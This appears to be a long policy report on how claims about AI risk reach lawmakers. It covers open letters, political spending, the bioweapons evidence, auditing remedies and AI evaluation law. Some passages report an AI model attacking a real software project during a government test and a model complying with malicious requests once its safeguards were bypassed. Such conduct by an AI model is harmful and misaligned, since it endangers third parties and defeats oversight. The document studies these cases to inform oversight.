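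Hardin also quotes the Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans oppose such a race and that experts want a ban. The 95% is everyone who didn't choose unregulated development, including people who may have been unsure. The 64% is a much more direct answer to the question. Not all the experts who signed see the proposal as a ban. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers among them, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

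### A letter from the other side

In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter stating that AI was not an existential threat to humanity and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it. More than 1,300 people signed it. BCS had an interest in the letter's call for professional standards in AI jobs, because it certifies computing professionals.

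The BCS letter and the extinction statement contradict each other, yet both organisers could truthfully say that many experts agreed with them. Suppose a field has 20,000 researchers, roughly the number AI Impacts tried to contact, and 1,000 of them sign a letter. At least 5% of the field agrees with the text. The other 19,000 may agree, disagree, dislike the wording or never have seen it, so the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. An opposing letter signed by 1,000 other researchers would only lower the upper limit to 95%.

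More signatures don't make an open letter a better measure of expert opinion. The *Statement on Superintelligence* had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but most people who sign a petition open to everyone aren't experts. Checking identities matters more, because false names, including that of China's president, Xi Jinping, appeared on the pause letter in its first days. The Future of Life Institute now uses email confirmation, filters for duplicates and human review. These checks establish that the people named really signed, which is valuable when they are influential. A policymaker can reasonably infer from the extinction statement that the heads of three leading developers were willing to endorse that warning in public, but not that most researchers were.

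### The International AI Safety Report

Von der Leyen also suggested in her speech that AI needed something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The closest thing so far is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Its advisory panel was nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

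Unlike an open letter, the report cites published research for its claims, so readers can check the evidence instead of counting names. It also describes disagreements among experts. For example, the first edition reported that some experts considered it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. This summary is harder to quote than "5%", but also harder to misread. It doesn't show how many experts hold each view, so a policymaker who wants to know that still needs a survey.

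Governments nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report but, unlike with the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, they don't approve the text line by line. This makes it harder for a government to remove an awkward finding but easier for it to disown the report. In February 2026, the United States declined to back the second edition.

Bengio, the chair, signed all three letters on AI risk and now leads a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI, so a reader could fairly suspect that he would favour evidence of danger. The choice of advisers partly offsets this. The first edition's advisers included Hinton and Russell, who share many of his fears, but also Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a "normal technology".

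A narrower objection is that the governments determined much of the report's content by choosing its subject. The report covers the risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them, so it doesn't weigh those risks against the benefits. An official who reads only this report will learn much more about the possible harms of AI than about what would be lost by delaying it.

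## Political money and paid campaigns about AI risk

Legislators also learn about AI from people who pay for election campaigns, online videos and congressional staff. Two rival networks led the campaign spending in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, whose main donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards.

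Both networks work through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Each network has one super PAC that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. Super PACs must name their donors, but each network also has a nonprofit that doesn't have to.

### Who pays

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and two pages from the publication Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, compile the networks' spending from federal filings. Anthropic's total comes from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

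| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One federal law that overrides stricter state laws | Binding safeguards, and no federal override without them |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Reported spending on congressional races | $37.6 million | $26.4 million by its two party committees |
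| Most expensive race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that Leading the Future's committees reported raising. Early in 2026 the network said it had raised more than $125 million, according to Particle News, but Leading the Future's official filing for 2025 shows $50.3 million. Pledges and money held by Build American AI may explain some of the difference. Pledges can fall through. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in the autumn that he had no plans to give again.

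On the safety side, most of the money comes from donors the public can't identify. Public First's two party committees had raised $29.2 million by the end of September, about 80% of it from Public First Action. That nonprofit said in June it had raised $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) put Anthropic's share at $20 million at the time, so other donors gave the remaining three-quarters.

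*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic supported the nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the company's money on elections. The condition matters less than it seems to, because a gift that covers the nonprofit's other costs frees other donors' money for elections. Citation Needed's *Public First* also lists $3.15 million given directly by Amodei and five Anthropic colleagues.

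Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. The network did not respond to Sledge's request for comment. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) notes that a watchdog accuses the network of breaking federal disclosure rules.

The industry's opponents outspent it on congressional races. Gage counts $44.4 million from groups that favour tougher rules, some of them funded by teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and $27.9 million from the industry's side. Citation Needed's higher figure for Leading the Future would narrow the gap but not close it. These totals exclude the $45 million that Meta put into a separate committee focused on state politics, as well as whatever the nonprofits spent on lobbying and general publicity.

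### Ads without AI, and videos without a sponsor

Particle News reports that the networks' ads in the primaries largely avoided AI and focused on immigration, Donald Trump and health care. The networks aimed their message about AI at politicians instead. Leading the Future copied the approach of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish its critics and reward its friends in both parties.

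In WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, Taylor Lorenz described a two-phase campaign by Build American AI on TikTok and Instagram. In the first phase, lifestyle influencers praised American AI. In the second, marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's technological rise as a threat. The suggested topics included jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The network had already promised at its launch to fight policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as Fortune (2025) reported.

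The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) called the videos "undisclosed influencer ads". The Project campaigns against large technology companies, so it had a reason to choose harsh words, but its complaint is serious. Even if a warning about Chinese AI is accurate, a viewer who thinks it is a lifestyle blogger's own opinion will give it more weight than one who knows that an AI lobbying group paid for it.

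Safety groups pay for online content too. The Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the open letters on AI risk, openly advertises a programme that funds videos and podcasts about the subject. Viewers of a particular video still depend on its maker to disclose the funding.

### Who pays the staff

Philanthropists were funding the safety side long before Public First existed. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who, like Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Some of the same money supports the evaluators who test AI models.

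In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy staff in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped create. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Horizon paid the fellows' salaries while they worked in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing Congress's attention away from present harms such as bias and towards speculative catastrophes, and that the licensing rules some of its members favoured would protect leading AI companies.

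Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not promote particular policies or select people for their belief in long-term AI risks. He said its fellows disagreed about whether such risks existed.

Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked. It didn't show that a funder had told a fellow what to write, or that any clause in a bill would have been different without the fellows. But a funder can have influence without giving instructions if the people it pays for already tend to share its concerns. Congressional offices have few technical staff, so an expert provided at no cost can influence which questions a legislator asks.

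That December, Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had similarly helped pay for a group of AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. No one has published evidence that either programme changed a bill.

### The bioweapons claim, from a study to a presidential order

One contested claim can be traced most of the way from a funded study to government policy. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee about a six-month study Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts. He said AI models could supply some of the specialist knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He also said that if progress continued, there was a substantial risk that models could supply all of it within two to three years, enabling many more people to carry out large attacks. Anthropic published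 a summary of the study but not its data.

Three months later President Biden signed an executive order that made developers report on their most powerful models. The order defined these partly by whether they could make it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Politico reported that RAND, a think tank, had helped draft the reporting requirements, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. RAND's president told staff that government departments had asked for its analyses, so officials may have been worried before any of this money arrived.

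When Biden signed the order, the claim was a forecast, with little public evidence that existing models gave real help with biological attacks. Experimental evidence came later and was weak at first. In January 2024 RAND published a test in which teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar test with 100 biologists and students and found small improvements that could have been due to chance. RAND deserves some credit for publishing a result that weakened the case its funder cared about.

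In April 2025 SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, reported that a later model, OpenAI's o3, had scored 43.8% on practical virology questions, compared with an average of 22.1% for expert virologists. But in a trial published in 2026 by another nonprofit, Active Site, AI did not help more novices complete laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger.

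The two to three years in Amodei's forecast have now passed. He was largely right about the knowledge AI could provide, but no laboratory study has yet shown that AI lets a novice do the work. This evidence can justify a reporting requirement, which is all the order imposed on most developers, but it is a poor basis for telling the public that anyone with a chatbot can make a plague.

Industry campaigners also often claim that state laws burden AI companies with conflicting rules. Build American AI announced a $10 million campaign for a single federal law in November 2025. The next month, when President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, the White House noted that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. Most bills never become law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that states adopted or enacted in 2025, many of them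 on narrow subjects such as deepfakes. Neither number measures what it costs a company to comply. The campaign probably did not persuade the White House, since the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, had already opposed state regulation for months. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune reported that the network would follow Sacks's position.

### What the money achieved

By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the November general election and lost them all. The biggest was South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline". The Democrats Public First backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost.

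Both sides' results mostly reflect how the parties did. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, only 3% of the $345 million spent by SLF PAC, the main Republican committee for Senate races, went to support a winner or oppose a loser, compared with 100% of the $281.5 million spent by WinSenate, a Democratic counterpart. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group could have built an excellent record just by opposing Republicans. Gage gives the same warning about two groups hostile to the AI industry whose 11 targets all lost.

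The June primary for New York's 12th District is more informative, because the main candidates were all Democrats. Alex Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the largest AI developers. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to stop him, and Public First spent almost twice as much to support him. Bores lost, but to another advocate of regulation, Micah Lasher, who Stan notes had also campaigned on AI safety. According to Bot Mutiny's account of Bores's interview with Sledge, he thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

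Campaigners drew bolder conclusions from the results. The Future of Life Institute published a statement by its head of US policy titled *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). In an exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out that more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living, and consider it unclear how much AI affected the congressional results. Their caution is somewhat more credible because they write for the Center for AI Safety, which would gain from a stronger claim. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, though they may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than whether AI is dangerous.

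Opinion polls don't suggest that either network created the public's unease. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, two years before Leading the Future existed, and was 50% in 2025. No published survey appears to have measured opinion before and after either network's advertising.

Research on other subjects gives reason to expect small effects. In *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2022), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman randomly assigned 31,404 voters to see different television ads from interest groups, on immigration or on discrimination against transgender people. Voters remembered the ads, but three of the four hardly changed anyone's opinion, and the effect of the fourth faded within a day. A video from an influencer people already trust might work better,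 but nobody has published a comparable test of the AI campaigns.

Some of the donors seem disappointed. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman called his own involvement a distraction. Both remarks are more believable because they hurt a network that wants politicians to fear it, but they also helped OpenAI distance itself from an unpopular campaign.

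Legislators may still have changed their behaviour in ways that can't be seen in election results. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway, which makes sense if it was buying goodwill. A legislator who quietly drops an AI bill to avoid a campaign like the one against Bores leaves no record. Many accounts of the industry's power assume that this happens, and it may, but the evidence so far is anecdotal. Researchers could look for it by comparing how many AI bills legislators sponsored before and after the New York primary, with retiring legislators, who had no campaign to fear, as the comparison group.

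## Remedies tested in auditing, medicine and AI evaluation

An experiment by economists on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, provides the best available evidence that conflicts of interest can distort measurements and that different rules can largely correct the problem. Nobody has run a similar experiment to test whether AI evaluators report different findings when the developer pays them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

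Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to be audited every year. The factory chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions on three visits and reported to the state regulator. The system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

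Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, worked with the regulator to test new rules at 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They chose 233 factories at random for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees (about $960) in the first year.
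- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits, typically about six days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old rules, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000. Many auditors had evidently been skipping measurements.

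J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports that auditors under the old rules recorded 7% of factories as over the legal limit for airborne particles, while repeat visits showed that the true figure was 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old reports falsely showed a factory within the limit, and the new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more accurately under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules and not from better auditors.

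The factories also cut pollution by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report. In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers doubled the number of government inspections at randomly chosen factories, and preliminary results showed no clear fall in pollution.

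Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new rules cost an extra $580 per factory each year, $400 for doing the measurements properly and $180 for checking them. They valued the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per factory but called both estimates tentative. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state.

The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Gujarat already had certification and rotation, so those weren't enough on their own.

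AI evaluation also differs from pollution auditing in Gujarat. Unlike engineers measuring smoke, evaluators don't agree on how to measure whether a model is dangerous. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, whereas few governments could do much to a developer after a bad report. Duflo and colleagues expected less misreporting from large nonprofit auditors with reputations to protect. METR and Apollo Research resemble those auditors more than they resemble small firms competing on price, so the 29% figure from Gujarat is a poor guide to how often they might mislead.

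### Drug trials and the limits of registration

Medicine has much more data on sponsorship, although nobody assigned the sponsors at random. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded ones were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If 50% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the industry-funded ones would. Part of this gap may be innocent, since companies would rather pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed.

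Cochrane's standard checks for bias couldn't explain the difference. Industry-funded studies did as well as the others on most of the checks, and better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment). A company can run a trial properly but test its drug against a weak rival, just as an AI developer can choose competitors that make its model look good on a properly run benchmark. Checklists such as AEF-1, which mostly record the conditions under which evaluators worked, could miss this kind of bias too.

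Adding other funders to an industry-funded trial may reduce bias towards the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 heavily cited trials with industry money and found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those that also had other funders. Publishing the full trial plan made no clear difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a public plan and 84% of those without one.

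Medicine's main defence against selective disclosure is registration, which requires researchers to state publicly, before they see any results, the main outcome they will measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials funded by the US government. None of the 30 trials from before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a benefit. All 25 trials from 2000 onward were registered, and only 2 (8%) found a benefit on their main outcome. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on another heart-related measure, so without registration researchers could have announced success in nearly half.

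This suggests, but doesn't prove, that registration caused the fall. Kaplan and Irvin divided their sample at the point when registration began, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible. For example, researchers may have had fewer promising heart drugs left to test.

Registration also depends on someone comparing the plan with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for 67 trials that appeared in five leading medical journals over six weeks. In 58 of them, the trial researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Goldacre's team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23, none of them in the *New England Journal of Medicine* or *JAMA*.

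Some companies and researchers never post their trial results. FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to fall under its reporting rules. According to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, the agency can impose fines of up to $10,000 a day but has imposed none in the past five years. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and only eight formal notices. But the register at least lets outsiders see which results are missing, which they can't do for an AI developer's private tests.

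### Making hidden tests visible

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a similar rule for AI. Before testing begins, the evaluator would record the question, the exact version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. The evaluator would have to explain any later change and report planned and exploratory tests separately. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a valid finding, so a developer couldn't get a clean report by withholding records.

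A register like this would cost little beyond staff time. Its main weakness is that a developer can privately run a benchmark overnight and register it the next morning, whereas a drug company can't secretly treat thousands of patients before registering a trial. Registration would therefore work best for tests that outsiders run. For a developer's own tests, someone would also need to check its computing records.

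Publishing the number of variants a company tried would be even easier, because Chatbot Arena already has the figures. Limiting that number would also help. Judging by the Arena's own figures, luck adds about 10 points to the best of 27 equally good variants but would add only about 4 to the best of three. A developer could get around both rules by training an AI judge to imitate the Arena's voters, using it to choose among a thousand versions in private, and submitting only one.

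Holdout sets address a different problem, which is that a developer may have seen the answers. They are expensive because experts have to write the questions and replace any that leak. They can also be too small to catch anyone. Suppose a model solves 25% of 250 problems whose solutions its developer holds, and an evaluator compares this with 50 withheld problems, the number Epoch AI planned for FrontierMath. If having the solutions made no difference, the standard error of the gap between the two scores would be

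$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times \left(\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{50}\right)} \approx 0.067$$

The gap would have to exceed about 13 percentage points before anyone could confidently rule out chance, so a developer that had gained 10 points from the solutions would probably go undetected.

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail listing the faults reviewers found, the hidden requirements in the tests and the checks for leaked questions. If some questions are cleaner than others, he wants a second score for the cleaner ones alone. He cites a 2024 study of two older coding tests, which found that models did far better on questions that resembled their training data than on others. He would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks, such as the one the coding company Cursor featured when it launched a model in May 2026.

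Audit trails take a lot of work because several engineers may have to review each question. A benchmark's owner would usually write its own trail, so readers would also need an outsider to recheck a random sample of questions, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

### Separating evaluators from developers' money

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is the closest AI proposal to Gujarat's central payment. Leading developers would pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. At the time, this was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Evaluators would also rotate between developers after a set period.

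The fund would fail if developers gained control of it, because they could then choose lenient evaluators together instead of separately. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, but they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, should start it. A fund also can't give evaluators access to models, so an evaluator with no financial tie to OpenAI would still need OpenAI's permission to inspect the inside of its models.

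Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of such a fund for second opinions when a company disputes a finding. It would be better to choose reports for a second opinion at random, because a company has no reason to dispute a report that is too favorable. Repeat visits in Gujarat caught that kind of error.

Limits on evaluators' shareholdings would remove a personal financial conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies to become evaluators often hold shares they can't sell yet. An evaluation organisation could keep them off any work that might affect the value of those shares. That would leave it short of staff, because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' employees, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The limits also wouldn't cover evaluators who own no shares but hope for a job at the company, so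 cooling-off periods are needed too.

### How much an audit can detect

Readers also need to know what an evaluator was in a position to find. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit, and offer cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

| Level | Length and cost | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
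| 2: Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: High | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

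Auditors need to work at level 2 or higher before they can expect to catch the selective disclosure that makes company figures so hard to interpret. At level 2 they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and read its internal records, while at level 1 they accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all leading AI systems and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible. A perplexity limit would probably need level 3, because someone would have to confirm that a developer had no secret training runs.

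Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A $10 million contribution from one developer could pay for at least 16 audits at level 1, or up to ten at level 2. A bigger danger is that companies will advertise a model as "audited" without stating the level. Some of the proposal's many co-authors have an interest in its success. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, now works at an institute that promotes AI auditing, and others work at METR, Apollo and Transluce.

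### Licensed verifiers

Several American states want to license auditors as independent verification organisations, which would check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws so far. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply for official status but doesn't require any developer to hire one. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have a financially independent auditor assess catastrophic risks every year.

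Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five verifiers. Companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits, which gives them a reason to look for the most lenient verifier, much as Gujarat's factories looked for cheap and compliant auditors. The state could prevent this by assigning verifiers at random. A draft federal bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, which would remove one of their reasons to be careful.

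Licensing costs more than the audits alone, because someone has to approve and oversee the verifiers and settle disputes about access. Kalkar and colleagues worry most about capture, which could happen even if no verifier took a developer's money. They describe a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Even an independent verifier would then be applying criteria that a developer had written. Kalkar and colleagues have an interest here too, since they want verifiers to cover everyday uses of AI and some of them work for a company that evaluates such uses.

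### Are government testers neutral?

Government testers don't need developers' money, but taxpayers have to fund them. Britain's AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year. Most government testers still depend on developers for access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the institute and Apollo each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

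International testing doesn't remove the influence of individual governments. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint exercises by a network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote fraud tasks and translated test data into Kiswahili for one exercise, but there is no record that it ran any models.

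In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The center reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The center could download DeepSeek's models and run them itself, so it didn't need the company's permission to test them.

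The center was much less independent of its own government. The commerce secretary presented the results as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The center tested how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, but did not test for American official narratives. Eric Hartford, who publishes modified open models and so has an interest in their reputation, objected that the government had turned ordinary weaknesses into a security scare without finding any back door or spying. The security figures may well be right, and anyone can download the same DeepSeek models to check them, but the government chose a comparison that suited its trade policy and promoted the result.

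Britain's institute set a more encouraging example in October 2026, when it published an investigation of the July test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. In replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. The report was embarrassing for the institute, which had left the model connected to the internet, and for Anthropic, whose cooperation the institute needs. This is good evidence that a government tester can be candid, though outsiders can't tell whether the institute publishes every unwelcome result.

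The US government has been more secretive about its latest testing. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. An analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

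Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether every company faces the same standard. There is no public evidence that the government has used the tests to favour a company. But the public would learn much more about a model's safety from its release if the government published its criteria, even while keeping the test questions secret.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a major new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. A developer that redacts these documents must explain why and keep the unredacted versions for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the reason was genuine.

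SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in every seven minutes or less at its annualised revenue of $81 billion. Damage to a company's reputation would therefore probably matter more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. Neither state requires developers to register their tests or publish every result.

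The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and Koivula and Tlaie note that the code requires independent assessment in some circumstances. The code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. They propose three levels of access, from sending a model questions to examining and modifying its internal workings. Without such definitions, a developer could argue that letting evaluators send questions for a few days was appropriate.

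Securities law covers a wider range of claims, including benchmark scores and revenue forecasts. American rules forbid even unlisted companies to mislead investors about important facts when selling shares. In 2025 prosecutors brought criminal charges against the founder of Nate, a shopping app, for allegedly raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing much of the work.

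The law is weaker against selective disclosure. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main antifraud rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. A developer that tells investors its model passed a safety test but hides three failures of the same test might be liable. If it never mentions the test, it is probably not liable under that rule, though it must disclose more when it first sells shares to the public. Private parties can sue under the rule only if they bought or sold the company's securities, so other people misled about a model's dangers would have no claim under it.
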